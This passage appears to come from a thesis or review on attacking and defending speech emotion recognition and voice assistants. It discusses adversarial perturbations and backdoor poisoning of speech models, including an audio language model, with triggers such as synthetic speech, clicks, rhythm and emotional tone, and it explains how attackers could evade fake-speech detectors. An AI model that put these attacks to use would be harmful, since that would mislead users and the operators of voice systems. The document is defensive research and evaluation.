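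Models can also mislabel a real human voice. In one example from the thesis, six people all heard fear in a recording, but Gemini 3 called it happy and gave a mistaken explanation. This single example was chosen to illustrate a failure, but it shows that an emotional profile clear to six people may not be clear to a model. Audio language models that rely on the words may be easier to influence with a sentence than with a tone of voice.

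Whether a synthetic sound conveys the chosen emotion to people depends on what they have to believe. Scherer and Oshinsky found that listeners can agree on the emotion in a set of tones, but those listeners knew the sounds were synthesised and had been asked to find emotions in them. Most of the experiments also offered a short list of labels, so someone who would describe a sound as "urgent" or "like an alarm" had to choose a label such as fear or anger if that was the closest option. Juslin and Laukka report that accuracy is slightly lower when listeners use their own words, though they still recognise the broad emotions.

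To convince someone that a real person is upset, a synthetic voice must express a recognisable emotion, sound human, and fit the words and the situation. It may also need to sound like somebody the listener knows. Neural speech can attempt all of this, unlike tones. But naming one of four emotions in a short EMIS clip doesn't measure belief, because a clip could score well while sounding like an actor. Testing belief would require playing real and synthetic emotional speech to people who don't know that some of it is synthetic, and asking them what they think is happening before asking about emotion.

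## Added perturbations and poisoned training data in emotion recognition

Synthetic voices and tones change a recogniser's output by reproducing cues that people associate with an emotion. An adversarial perturbation doesn't need these cues because it exploits errors in the model, so a perturbation that changes the output from "sad" to "happy" may leave the voice's pitch, pace and loudness almost unchanged.

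An attacker can also poison the training data with examples that teach the recogniser a hidden rule. People can add perturbations to their own speech to stop a service from inferring how they feel.

### The smallest change that alters the label

Chang, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *STAA-Net*, write the attacker's task as an optimisation problem. In general form, it is

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) and |δ(n)| < ε for every sample n

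Here f(x) is the label that the model gives to recording x, δ is the perturbation, and ε limits how much any one sample may change. The size ‖δ‖ can be the perturbation's energy or, as in *STAA-Net*, the number of samples it changes. In this version, any wrong label counts as a success, while a targeted attack must produce a particular label.

A small δ can be enough because the effects of many tiny changes can add up. In a simplified example, suppose a three-second recording has 48,000 samples, and changing any one of them by ε moves the score for "happy" by 0.001, up or down depending on the direction of the change. Random changes mostly cancel out and typically move the score by 0.001 × √48,000, or about 0.2. An attacker who chooses the direction of every change can move the score by 48 with an equally strong perturbation.

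Real networks are more complex, but *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems* (2019) found the same contrast in a speech recogniser. A single computed perturbation, added to many recordings, succeeded 65% of the time, while random noise of the same size succeeded far less often.

Computing features can enlarge the change further. Suppose one mel band contains a ten-thousandth of the speech's energy, and a perturbation with a thousandth of the speech's energy lies entirely in that band. The perturbation is 30 decibels weaker than the speech, but it increases the band's energy about elevenfold and raises the natural log of that energy by 2.4.

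Mousavi, Sherafat and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization*, describe what happens in learned features. If z(x) is the list of features for a recording, the perturbation moves it by r = z(x + δ) − z(x). Let m(x) be the distance from z(x) to the nearest boundary between two labels. The label can't change if

‖r‖ < m(x)

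A longer movement changes the label only if it crosses a boundary, and the attacker chooses δ to make it do so.

### How much accuracy emotion recognisers lose

Mousavi and colleagues trained classifiers on features from wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM to distinguish four emotions in IEMOCAP. They then added perturbations limited to a thousandth of the speech's energy, assuming the attacker knew everything about the model. Accuracy fell from 67.5–71.2% to 0.8–1.3%.

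The scores were below the 25% or so expected from guessing among four emotions, so the perturbations pushed the models towards wrong answers rather than just hiding the evidence. The scores were this low partly because a recording counted as correct only if the model resisted all four kinds of attack. Keyword recognition kept slightly more of its accuracy, falling from about 95% to between 5.5% and 7.5%. Emotion labels may be easier to change because the models are less certain of them, which would leave more recordings close to the boundary between two labels.

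Mousavi and colleagues point out that people may still hear a perturbation that stays within an energy limit. A steady perturbation would be most noticeable in pauses, where no speech covers it.

Facchinetti, Simonetta and Ntalampiras (2024), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks against Speech Emotion Recognition Models*, had already compared seven attacks on acted speech in three languages. They trained the same type of network on log-mel spectrograms from each dataset, with five emotions per dataset. Five attacks used full knowledge of the model and two used only its output. The table gives the models' accuracy after the attacks.

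| Condition | German (EmoDB) | Italian (EMOVO) | English (RAVDESS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 90.9% | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Strongest attack with full knowledge | 1.3% | 2.2% | 1.7% |
| Weakest attack with full knowledge | 10.9% | 8.6% | 14.6% |
| Output only, many small changes | 4.5% | 7.6% | 20.4% |
| Output only, a few points of the spectrogram | 54.7% | 36.4% | 32.2% |

Hiding a model's internal details gives limited protection if an attacker can keep submitting inputs and reading the outputs. Differences between languages, and between male and female voices, were mostly small.

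The accuracies before the attacks are probably too high. Facchinetti and colleagues divided the recordings at random, so the test set included speakers from the training set, and they seem to have made altered copies of the recordings before dividing them. They also removed anger from all three datasets, so the networks never had to recognise it. These choices don't explain why accuracy collapsed under attack, but they mean the networks do not represent well a recogniser that works on strangers.

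### From a spectrogram to a real room

Facchinetti and colleagues altered spectrograms rather than the recordings themselves. Because neighbouring frames overlap, an altered spectrogram may not match any waveform exactly, and converting it back to audio can damage the speech. Listeners could usually detect the rebuilt recordings by a drop in volume.

Testa, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Privacy against Real-Time Speech Emotion Detection via Acoustic Adversarial Evasion*, found a worse version of this problem. Two standard attacks misled emotion recognisers on over 90% of recordings when only the features were changed. But when the altered features were converted back to sound, the speech was too garbled for a speech recogniser to transcribe correctly.

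Perturbing the waveform directly avoids this step, but the loudspeaker, room and microphone then change the signal during playback. Yakura and Sakuma (2018), in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, report that echoes and background noise defeated earlier perturbations against speech recognisers. They simulated playback when computing their own perturbations, which still worked in a real room without listeners noticing them. Their experiment tested transcription. Researchers measured the near-zero accuracies of the emotion recognisers by feeding data straight into the models, so those results don't show what would happen after playback.

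They don't show the effect of compression either. In principle, a codec that drops inaudible detail could remove part of a perturbation designed to be inaudible, but should remove less of one with more energy at clearly audible frequencies.

There is more evidence on whether perturbations transfer between models. Facchinetti and colleagues describe an early experiment by Gong and Poellabauer in which perturbations made for one emotion recogniser also worked on another. Chang and colleagues trained a network to produce perturbations in one step, without a separate calculation for each recording. They report that its perturbations also fooled more advanced emotion recognisers than the one it was trained against. An attacker may therefore be able to develop perturbations on their own model, although success on a similar research model doesn't guarantee success on a commercial one.

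### Noise that hides emotion from a smart speaker

Testa and colleagues built a privacy device that provides a stronger test of emotion perturbations in a real room. After detecting the wake word, it plays a quiet pattern of tones while the person speaks to a smart speaker. A search program prepares the pattern in advance by trying many on recorded speech and favouring those that mislead a stand-in emotion recogniser but leave the transcript intact.

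Testa and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the emotion recogniser gave the wrong emotion and the speech recogniser got the words right. They first mixed the tones with recordings digitally and tested seven emotion recognisers that had not been used in the search. The attack succeeded between 67% and 85% of the time against six of them, but only 30% of the time against the seventh, which used wav2vec. The lower rate is relevant to current systems, many of which use learned features of that kind.

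They then played recorded speech to two Amazon smart speakers from different distances, with the device's loudspeaker touching the smart speaker. The success rate ranged from 82% at about 60 centimetres to 71% at 2.7 metres, and the word error rate stayed between 1% and 2%. The loudest pattern measured 50 decibels in a room with 46 decibels of background noise. In a survey of 19 students, 17 called the noise noninvasive or inaudible.

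The smart speakers' recordings had passed through Amazon's audio processing, so the tones survived both that processing and transmission through the air. In the digital tests, changing the sampling rate or rebuilding the sound from a mel spectrogram lowered success by at most 9 percentage points. Neither is a full test of compression, but both are lossy and might have removed a more delicate signal.

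The test conditions were also easier than those in an ordinary home. The speech came from the two women in TESS, and the search for patterns had used other recordings of the same women. Patterns made for one group of speakers did not work on people outside it, so each household would need its own pattern and some labelled recordings. The emotion recognisers were research models, and the experiment doesn't show whether Amazon analyses emotion in such recordings or how well any Amazon system would resist the patterns.

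Testa and colleagues did not test the effect of a company retraining its recogniser. They assume a company couldn't do this because it would have neither the user's clean speech nor the correct emotion labels. This assumption seems too generous, since a company that knew the method could add similar tones to a public dataset that already has labels. Each household's pattern is different, which would make this harder but not impossible. In Mousavi and colleagues' experiment, retraining wav2vec 2.0 on perturbed emotional speech raised its accuracy under attack from 0.8% to 38.7%. Those were digital perturbations rather than played tones, but the result is a reason to expect that retraining would weaken the protection.

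### Disguising the voice itself

Editing the voice can also hide emotion, but it tends to make the words harder to transcribe. *Emotionless* (2019) converted emotional speech to neutral speech before it reached a voice assistant. This cut emotion recognition accuracy by 96%, but the word error rate averaged 35%, far too high for spoken commands. Testa and colleagues also tried simulating a different vocal tract length. Depending on the recogniser, the emotion was misidentified and the words transcribed correctly in only 19% to 46% of cases.

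A simpler option is an ordinary phone app that changes pitch and tempo. *Exploring Audio Editing Features as User-Centric Privacy Defenses* (2025) reports that the models it tested, including audio language models, consistently failed to infer emotion accurately from speech edited this way. It leaves open whether someone could reverse the edits. If an app always raises pitch by 25%, multiplying the new pitch by 0.8 restores the original, so a fixed setting would protect people only until the service identified it.

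*The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to disguise who is speaking while preserving the words and the emotion. Someone who uses this kind of anonymising tool may therefore still reveal how they feel. Changing the voice also cannot hide emotion that the words reveal, although Testa and colleagues argue that smart speaker commands rarely contain emotional language.

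### Training data with a hidden trigger

A backdoor is a rule that an attacker plants in a model during training. The attacker adds a distinctive signal, called the trigger, to some training recordings and changes their labels to a chosen emotion, such as anger. The model learns to associate the trigger with anger. It still works normally on ordinary speech, so routine tests may not reveal the backdoor. Anyone who adds the trigger to a happy recording can then make the model label it angry. Unlike an adversarial perturbation, the trigger doesn't need to be recalculated for each recording.

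Huang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Speech Emotion Recognition via TTS-Generated Poisoning*, used a short piece of synthetic speech as the trigger. They mixed it into existing recordings from four datasets and trained four self-supervised speech models on each dataset. The table gives the average share of test recordings that the models labelled as angry when the trigger was present and 60% of the training data had been poisoned.

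| Dataset | Emotions | Labelled angry | Share actually angry, if emotions are equally common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic (ANAD) | 3 | 96.0% | 33% |
| French (CaFE) | 7 | 75.0% | 14% |
| Mandarin (CASIA) | 6 | 47.2% | 17% |
| English (JL Corpus) | 10 | 78.7% | 10% |

The last column matters because Huang and colleagues include recordings that were angry to begin with, which a model can label as angry without any backdoor. (The averages here come from their results for each model. Their text gives higher ones, such as 80.0% for French.)

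The poisoning ratios are high, although their abstract describes them as low. An attacker who controls 60% of the training data controls most of what the model learns. On the English dataset, the attack on wav2vec 2.0 passed 80% success with about 40% of the data poisoned. Average accuracy on clean recordings fell only from 87.0% to 84.6%, but that average covers all poisoning levels up to 60%, so it may understate the loss at the highest levels.

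One example also fits the main results poorly. With the trigger present, a poisoned model labelled an average of 2% of recordings correctly across the seven emotions in the French data. If the trigger reliably produced "angry", the model should still have labelled the angry recordings correctly, but a 2% average means it did so for at most 14% of them. In this example, the trigger seems to have disrupted the model's labelling more than it pushed the labels towards "angry". Huang and colleagues call the trigger imperceptible but report no listening test.

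Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues (2025), in *Where Do Backdoors Live?*, needed much less poisoned data to attack a small audio language model made of a speech encoder, a language model and a connector between them. The trigger was a typewriter click as loud as the speech, so people could hear it but might take it for background noise. With 7.5% of the training data poisoned, the click made the system answer "angry" in 74% to 99% of cases, depending on the encoder.

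A backdoor can also spread when developers reuse a component. Fortier and colleagues kept a poisoned encoder fixed and trained the rest of the system on clean data, and the trigger still worked 63.5% of the time. The rate was 19% when they reused only the poisoned connector and 17% when they reused only the poisoned language model, about what random guessing among six emotions would produce. Developers often download a speech encoder trained by someone else, so checking their own training data isn't enough to rule out a backdoor.

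### Pitch, rhythm and emotional tone as triggers

A trigger can also be a change to the voice. *Imperceptible Rhythm Backdoor Attacks* (2024) explains that a louder noise trigger works more often but is easier to notice, while a change in pitch, timbre or rhythm adds no separate sound. The paper uses an altered speech rhythm as its trigger. *Pmeta-TLA* (2026) describes an earlier method that raises the pitch by several semitones, and notes that the limited range of pitch shifts allows only one backdoor.

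Emotional tone can also trigger a backdoor. *EmoAttack* (2024) uses emotional voice conversion to change the tone of speech, and reports that this was an effective trigger in two speech classification tasks. *EmoBack* (2024) uses emotional prosody against systems that identify speakers. In principle, a person could activate such a backdoor by speaking in the right tone, without any equipment. Other people might also activate it by accident, which could expose the attack.

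These methods target systems that recognise words or speakers, for which tone should be irrelevant. Prosodic triggers are harder to assess in an emotion recogniser because pitch and rhythm are legitimate evidence of emotion. If a poisoned model labels a recording "angry" after its pitch is raised, a model trained on clean data might do the same, and so might a listener. To measure the backdoor's effect, a tester would have to run the same edited recordings through the clean model and count only the poisoned model's additional "angry" labels.

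## Defences and how well they hold up

Engineers can defend a voice system by changing how they train its model, filtering the sound before it reaches the model, adding a detector for suspicious audio, or limiting what the system does with the model's output. Each of these has a drawback, usually that the system rejects or misinterprets some genuine speech. A defence that stops every known manipulation may also fail against an attacker who designs a new one to get around it.

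### Training on altered speech

Augmentation adds altered copies of recordings to the training data and keeps their labels. If T is an alteration, such as a change of tempo, the model learns from both x and T(x) with the same label, which pushes it towards

f(T(x)) = f(x)

Vieting, Kannen and colleagues (2025) compared several alterations in *Regularizing Learnable Feature Extraction for Automatic Speech Recognition*. They trained speech recognisers on 311 hours of English phone calls, using either log-mel spectrograms or features the network learned from the waveform. The table gives word error rates on unaltered calls. Every version, including the one in the first row, was also trained with random stretches of time and frequency blanked out.

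| Alteration during training | Log-mel | Learned features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0% | 13.2% |
| Speed (tempo and pitch together) | 13.1% | 13.3% |
| Tempo only | 12.6% | 12.6% |
| Pitch only | 13.2% | 13.4% |
| Amplitude, distorted by a power curve | 12.6% | 13.2% |
| Amplitude, compressed | 12.6% | 13.2% |
| Slight change in spectral tilt | 12.7% | 13.0% |

Tempo changes clearly worked best for learned features and tied with the two amplitude changes for log-mel input. They may have helped because they vary the timing of the network's input while leaving each sound's spectrum nearly the same. They worked best over a wide range, up to 30% slower or faster, whereas pitch shifts of more than two semitones made recognition worse.

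The differences are small, and each row is the best of several settings, so a gap of 0.1 or 0.2 points means little. Vieting and colleagues shifted the pitch by changing the tempo and then resampling the recording to its original length, which also moves the formants. Their pitch result therefore doesn't show what happens when a recogniser trains on pitch shifts that leave the formants in place.

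A lower error rate on ordinary phone calls also does not show that a recogniser resists manipulation. Measuring that resistance requires altered test recordings, including kinds of alteration that were absent from the training data. A model trained with white noise, for example, may still fail on speech with crowd noise.

### Why an emotion recogniser shouldn't ignore pitch

Augmentation assumes that a recording's label is still correct after the edit. Raising the pitch of "turn on the light" doesn't change the words, so it makes sense to train an English speech recogniser to ignore the difference. The same edit may change the emotion listeners hear, however, so the label used to train an emotion recogniser may no longer be correct.

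Suppose a speaker's calm voice averages 180 Hz and her excited voice 225 Hz. Raising the pitch of the calm recordings by 25% and still labelling them "calm" gives the model calm examples at 225 Hz. If pitch were the only difference between the two states, the model could no longer separate them. But excitement also changes loudness, timing and spectral tilt, so the model would lose only part of its evidence.

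The tempo changes that helped Vieting and colleagues' recognisers have the same drawback, because aroused speakers tend to talk faster. Alterations that don't change the emotion people hear, such as a different microphone or faint background noise, are safer for training an emotion recogniser. For larger changes, developers can play a sample of the altered recordings to listeners and relabel those whose emotion now sounds different. This is slow, but without it the model may learn to classify a voice that people hear as excited as calm.

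Training on adversarial perturbations avoids that labelling problem, since people should hear the same emotion in the altered recording. But it has helped only partly, and in the experiment described earlier, the retrained emotion recogniser still got most of the attacked recordings wrong. Neither method reliably removes a backdoor, because altered copies of poisoned recordings keep the attacker's labels.

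### Filtering the input

A filter tries to remove the manipulation and keep the speech. What it can remove depends on what it discards:

| Filter | What it can remove | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling to a lower rate | Everything above half the new rate | Perturbations at lower frequencies |
| Lossy compression | Faint detail that louder sound masks | Audible tones and noise |
| Removing inaudible sound | Perturbations that people can't hear | Hidden commands that people hear as noise |
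| Dropping random samples | Patterns that depend on exact sample values | Commands that the recogniser matches easily |

None of these filters removes a pitch edit, a stretched vowel or a synthetic voice. All three occupy the same frequencies as ordinary speech, so a filter that removed them would remove real speech too. Filtering also comes too late for commands carried on ultrasound. Distortion in the microphone can turn the ultrasound into audible frequencies before the software receives the signal, and the result looks like normal input.

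Carlini and colleagues tested the last filter in the table on the simpler of their two kinds of hidden command, the kind made by degrading recordings. They expected these commands to be only just recognisable to a machine, so that a little extra damage would stop them. The filter kept a random share of the samples and dropped the rest. They sent 16,440 normal and 27,589 degraded sentences to Google's speech recogniser, with these results:

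| Samples kept | Degraded sentences transcribed correctly | Loss of accuracy on normal speech |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 41.7% | – |
| 92% | 26.6% | 1.1 points |
| 80% | 7.5% | 14.4 points |

Carlini and colleagues conclude that such a filter can effectively eliminate hidden commands while permitting normal speech, but no setting in the table does both. The gentle filter left nearly two thirds of the working commands intact, while the strong one stopped most of them but made the recogniser much worse for all users.

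Because the filter drops different samples each time, an attacker can't know in advance which ones will survive. An attacker can play the sound again, however. If a command gets through on 20% of plays, and each play is independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

When a filter T is placed in front of a recogniser f, the system's output for a sound x is f(T(x)), and an attacker who knows about the filter can look for sounds that fool this combination instead of f alone. A fair evaluation therefore needs an adaptive test, in which the attacker knows the defence and tries to defeat it. Testing the filter only on sounds made for the unprotected recogniser measures how fragile those sounds are, not how well the filter withstands an adaptive attack.

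Filters can also be used to detect attacks. The system transcribes both the original sound and a filtered copy, and flags the input if the transcripts differ. Filtering should not change the transcript of clear speech, but it may change the transcript if the audio contains a fragile adversarial perturbation. It may also change the transcript of mumbled or distant speech, so false alarms would be most common for people whose speech the recogniser already transcribes least accurately.

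### Detecting hidden commands

Carlini and colleagues also built a simple classifier, based on logistic regression, to tell hidden commands from normal speech. It used the means and standard deviations of common acoustic features. It caught 99.8% of the hidden commands and wrongly rejected 0.2% of the normal ones.

Those test commands came from the same process as the training commands. Carlini and colleagues then tried 51 commands of their stronger kind, built directly from the recogniser's model, and the classifier caught only 69.3%. These commands differed from the examples the classifier had learned from, but nobody had designed them to evade it.

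For a hidden command to work, the recogniser must accept it and people must not understand it. An adaptive attacker would also need the classifier to label it normal. This third condition narrows the choice of sounds and might force the command to sound more like speech, which would help people notice it. Only a search can show whether any sounds meet all three conditions, so neither 99.8% nor 69.3% measures how well the classifier would do against such an attacker. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved their defences secure and that better-designed commands would probably defeat them.

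Another approach is to check commands with a different kind of sensor. *Defeating Hidden Audio Channel Attacks on Voice Assistants via Audio-Induced Surface Vibrations* (2019) uses low-cost motion sensors to detect hidden commands from the vibrations sound produces in a surface. Motion sensors respond to sound differently from microphones, so a noise that matches speech in the features extracted from a microphone recording may not match it in the vibrations.

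The attacker has to match two measurements of the same sound. This is a better reason for confidence than a high score on old examples, but it isn't proof. An adaptive test would let the attacker record the vibrations from many candidate sounds and keep those that resemble speech in both measurements.

### Detecting synthetic speech

A synthetic speech detector scores each recording, and the designer chooses the threshold at which a recording counts as fake. With a stricter threshold, the detector misses fewer fakes but rejects more real people. Researchers usually report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the detector is as likely to miss a fake as to flag a real recording. At an equal error rate of 25%, it misses a quarter of the fakes and flags a quarter of the real recordings.

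In *Pitch Imperfect*, Warren, Olszewski and colleagues (2025) built a detector from six measurements: the mean and standard deviation of pitch, jitter, shimmer, and the mean and standard deviation of the harmonics-to-noise ratio. They tested it on data from ASVspoof 2021, a public competition in detecting fake speech. Its equal error rate was 24.7%, similar to the rates of the competition's four reference detectors (22.4% to 25.6%).

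Warren and colleagues also report 93% accuracy, but calling every recording fake would give 96.3%, because the test has 589,212 fakes and only 22,617 real recordings. The equal error rate is more useful, and it rose from 4.0% on the training data to 10.5% on new recordings of the same speakers and 24.7% on the final test, which includes fakes from over 100 methods. Six voice measurements evidently don't separate real speech from every kind of fake.

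Many attackers compute a perturbation from gradients, which show how the detector's score would change with a small change to each audio sample. Warren and colleagues claim that their pitch measurement gives these attackers no smooth gradient to follow. They use Boersma's method, whose path search chooses between candidate pitches, and a tiny change to the sound can either leave that choice as it was or switch it abruptly.

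For comparison, they attacked RawNet2, the best of the reference detectors, which works on the waveform and does have gradients. On 2,800 recordings, changes of at most half a percent of full amplitude cut its accuracy to 0.7%. The same altered recordings had little effect on the pitch-based detector. This is good evidence that RawNet2 is fragile, but the changes were designed to fool RawNet2, so the pitch-based detector was not tested against an attack designed for it.

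Warren and colleagues overstate their detector's security when they conclude that a gradient-based attacker can't succeed against it. An attacker could compute gradients through a neural pitch tracker such as CREPE, and the resulting perturbation might transfer to the detector. Attackers can also work without gradients, as in the attacks described earlier that used only an emotion recogniser's outputs, or they could edit the six measurements directly by resynthesis. The detector's pitch tracker still rules out the easiest attack.

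### Whether emotion helps a fake to pass

Most older collections of fake speech are emotionally neutral, so detectors trained on them might fail on emotional voices. *EmoFake* (Zhao, Yi and colleagues, 2024) tested this with recordings in which voice conversion had changed the speaker's emotion. Two detectors trained on ASVspoof 2019 had higher equal error rates on the English emotional fakes than on that competition's own test. The rate rose from 1.96% to 9.83% for AASIST and from 6.02% to 45.03%, close to guessing, for SENet.

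Emotion may not be the main cause. AASIST's error rate was higher on ASVspoof 2021, at 16.11%, than on the emotional fakes. Its error rate on EmoFake ranged from 1.45% to 26.40% depending on which conversion system made the fakes, so each system's particular flaws seem to matter a great deal. The test for each language used only one man and one woman, and all its fakes were made from sad recordings.

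Retraining on emotional fakes lowered the AASIST detector's error to 3.65% in English. In Chinese, it raised AASIST's error from 9.50% to 11.32%, although the other four detectors improved.

Mahapatra, Ulgen and colleagues (2025), in *Can Emotion Fool Anti-spoofing?*, made a more direct comparison. They used three recent synthesisers to make 36,000 clips in neutral, happy, angry and sad voices, a dataset they call EmoSpoof-TTS. RawNet2, trained on ASVspoof 2019, had these equal error rates:

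| Synthesiser | Neutral fakes | Emotional fakes |
|---|---|---|
| StyleTTS2 | 39.00% | 44.03% |
| F5-TTS | 38.08% | 42.97% |
| CosyVoice | 42.17% | 42.44% |

RawNet2's error on the ASVspoof 2019 test was 4.60%. Nearly all of the increase over that figure appears with neutral voices from the newer synthesisers, and emotion adds 0.3 to 5 percentage points. Emotion can therefore help fool a detector, but using an old detector against a new synthesiser is a much larger problem.

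Further training on EmoSpoof-TTS reduced RawNet2's error to 9.65%, even on speakers and a synthesiser that weren't in the training data. Sad fakes remained harder to detect than neutral ones, with errors of 13.67% and 5.83%. Mahapatra and colleagues then made four copies of the detector, trained each further on one emotion, and used an emotion recogniser to decide how much weight to give each copy. This lowered the error to 5.33%. However, the copy trained further on happy speech had an error of 5.02% across all the emotions when used by itself, so the extra training may have mattered more than the weighting. Relying on an emotion recogniser to weight the detectors also gives an attacker another component to manipulate.

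In *ProSDD* (Mahapatra, Ulgen and colleagues, 2026), most of the same team tried to teach a detector what natural prosody is like before training it on fakes. They hid short stretches of real speech from a self-supervised model and trained it to match each one to the right speaker, pitch, energy and pattern of voicing. They then trained it to detect fakes while continuing the matching task. The table gives equal error rates. XLSR-SLS is an earlier detector that also uses a self-supervised model.

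| Detector | Training data | ASVspoof 2019 | ASVspoof 2024 | EmoFake | EmoSpoof-TTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RawNet2 | 2019 | 4.60% | 40.67% | 21.71% | 43.04% |
| AASIST | 2019 | 0.83% | 35.53% | 13.64% | 31.06% |
| XLSR-SLS | 2019 | 0.56% | 25.43% | 8.84% | 18.92% |
| ProSDD | 2019 | 0.42% | 16.14% | 3.70% | 9.54% |
| ProSDD | 2024 | 19.04% | 7.38% | 25.06% | 11.96% |

(AASIST's 13.64% on EmoFake is well above the 9.83% that Zhao and colleagues measured, so a gap of a few points between papers means little.)

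ProSDD roughly halved the error of the next best detector on emotional fakes, but its error depended heavily on the training data. When trained on ASVspoof 2024, it had an error of 25.06% on EmoFake. ASVspoof 2024 contains only speech synthesised from text, while EmoFake contains only converted recordings, so a detector can apparently learn to catch fakes made by one method and still miss those made by another.

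It is also unclear how much the prosody exercise contributed. Without it, the error rose from 3.70% to 14.02% on EmoFake, but only from 9.54% to 10.02% on EmoSpoof-TTS. The version without it also had an error of 6.78% on the easy ASVspoof 2019 test, where XLSR-SLS had 0.56%, so it may have been an unusually weak comparison.

Nallaguntla, Kshirsagar and Avila (2026) tested which speech sounds best reveal a fake. In *Phoneme-Level Deepfake Detection Across Emotional Conditions Using Self-Supervised Embeddings*, they cut real and converted emotional speech into phonemes and trained a separate classifier for each phoneme on features from WavLM. They report accuracy rather than equal error rates, and guessing would give about 50%. Across four emotions and two conversion systems, accuracy ranged from 82% to 89% for the "j" in "judge" and from 70% to 78% for "t". They conclude that complex vowels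 and hissing sounds are the hardest to fake because their spectra are more detailed or change faster.

This is plausible, but rarity could explain part of the pattern. The phonemes with the largest measured differences, such as "j", "ch" and the vowel in "book", are uncommon in English, while those with the smallest, such as "t" and "n", are among the most common. Estimating a distribution over about a thousand WavLM features from few examples tends to exaggerate differences. The study used only two speakers, and the accuracies for the vowel in "boy" are all multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that vowel was tested on only 16 examples.

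Even a reliable result of this kind would help attackers as well as defenders, because it would show synthesiser developers which phonemes to improve. None of the tests on emotional fakes was adaptive, meaning that none used fakes designed to evade detection. Their results therefore apply to much ordinary synthetic speech, but not to fakes made by a determined fraudster.

### Checking who is speaking

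Speaker verification compares a voice with recordings of the owner. It blocks a stranger's commands and many sounds from a television, but is much less effective against an imitation of the owner's voice. In 2016 Carlini and colleagues cited a synthetic copy of George W. Bush's voice made from as little as ten minutes of speech. Mahapatra and colleagues' 2025 study describes synthesisers that need only a few seconds of speech.

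Speaker verification also has to work for guests, children and owners with a cold. If it rejects the owner too often, people switch it off. A public kiosk can't use it because it has no earlier recordings of its users' voices to compare against. Carlini and colleagues mention kiosks for people with impaired vision, who may have no easy alternative to speech.

A wearable device can check a speaker's body vibrations, which a distant loudspeaker doesn't easily control. *Continuous Authentication for Voice Assistants* (2017) describes VAuth, which fits into glasses, earphones or a necklace and accepts a command only if the wearer's vibrations match the speech picked up by the assistant's microphone. Even a perfect copy of the owner's voice played through a loudspeaker should fail, because the owner's body isn't producing it.

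*Defending against Thru barrier Stealthy Voice Attacks via Cross Domain Sensing* (2023) describes a system for detecting attack sounds played from behind a barrier, which weakens some frequencies more than others. The system compares the assistant's recording with one from the user's wearable. It replays the sounds through the wearable's speaker and measures the resulting vibrations, concentrating on the phonemes that barriers change most. Its equal error rate was below 4% for replayed speech, synthetic speech and hidden commands. These results are for attacks through a barrier and are little guide to how well the system would detect a loudspeaker in the same room.

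Combining checks helps most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose one check misses 10% of attacks and another misses 20%. If their mistakes are independent and a command must pass both, the attacker succeeds in

0.10 × 0.20 = 2%

of attempts. But false alarms add up. If the checks wrongly reject 1% and 2% of real commands, together they reject 1 − 0.99 × 0.98, or almost 3%. And the 2% figure holds only if the checks really are independent. A classifier and a speaker verifier that both depend on the spectral envelope from one microphone may accept the same fake, whereas a body vibration sensor should fail in different situations.

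### Confirmation before action

The simplest protection is for the device to alert the user with a beep, light or vibration when it accepts a command. Carlini and colleagues considered whether an attacker could cancel a beep by playing an inverted copy of its sound wave, and found this nearly impossible even under assumptions that favoured the attacker. However, people get used to alerts and stop noticing them, and an alert comes too late if the command has already opened a door.

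Asking the user to confirm a command by saying "yes" adds little protection, because an attacker can hide a "yes" as easily as a command. A random challenge is better, but a machine that picks up the audio may be able to answer it. Carlini and colleagues tested Google's speech recogniser on 50 audio puzzles from each of two services. The puzzles were meant to be easy for people and hard for computers, but the recogniser perfectly transcribed more than two thirds of one set and more than half of the other. Recognisers have improved greatly since 2016, and the puzzles were already hard for people.

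Confirming a command with a button or phone screen is safer than confirming it aloud, because sound alone can't press it. It is also less convenient than speaking, and it can exclude people who use voice commands because they can't see a screen or move their hands. Designers can limit the burden by asking for confirmation only before actions that could cause harm or are hard to undo, such as unlocking a door or sending money, and not for routine ones like setting a timer. The owner should be able to choose a confirmation method they can use, such as a switch or a trusted wearable.

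### Abstaining when words and voice conflict

An emotion recogniser can also give no answer. A cautious design would use one model for the transcript and another for the sound, and report an emotion only if their results match. If someone changes "terrible" to "wonderful" but leaves the voice angry, the system would report "uncertain" rather than "happy".

Abstaining when the words and the voice conflict would help some models more than others. The audio language models tested on the EMIS dataset relied almost entirely on the words, so nearly all their errors about the voice came from clips with a conflict, and abstaining on those clips would avoid most of them. For gpt-audio-1.5, a stronger conflict raised the odds of error only modestly, so abstaining would remove few errors and discard many correct answers.

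The system also has to detect when the voice and the words convey different emotions. On EMIS, the recogniser that used only sound matched the intended emotion less than half the time, so a system relying on it would often report false conflicts and sometimes miss real ones. A self-supervised model that has learned words as well as tone isn't fully independent of the transcript. And if an attacker synthesises an angry sentence in an angry voice, both models will label it angry and the system will report that result with high confidence.

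Sarcasm, politeness and attempts to hide distress all produce conflicts without any manipulation, so a conflict is a reason to ask the speaker or pass the case to a person rather than evidence of tampering.

### Who bears the cost of false alarms

Attacks are rare compared with ordinary speech, so even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 callers to a bank use synthetic voices, and the bank's detector has an equal error rate of 10%, slightly worse than ProSDD's on EmoSpoof-TTS. It catches 9 of the 10 but also flags 99 of the 990 real customers, so 11 of every 12 alarms are false. Such an alarm could justify asking the caller another question, but not refusing service.

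The average can also hide differences between people. When Carlini and colleagues tried their hidden-command classifier on 569 recordings of people with various accents, the false-alarm rate rose from 0.2% to 0.8%. Someone who gives 20 commands a day would have one wrongly rejected about every six days instead of every 25. The recordings came from a different collection, so differences in microphones or rooms may explain some of the increase.

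Detectors based on prosody pose a particular risk to people with unusual voices. Warren and colleagues warn that their detector could label someone synthetic because of a naturally monotone voice or a speech disorder. In the audio segments that influenced it most, the fakes had more jitter and shimmer than the real voices, and hoarse voices also tend to have more of both. ProSDD learned natural prosody from audiobook readings, which contain few unusual voices.

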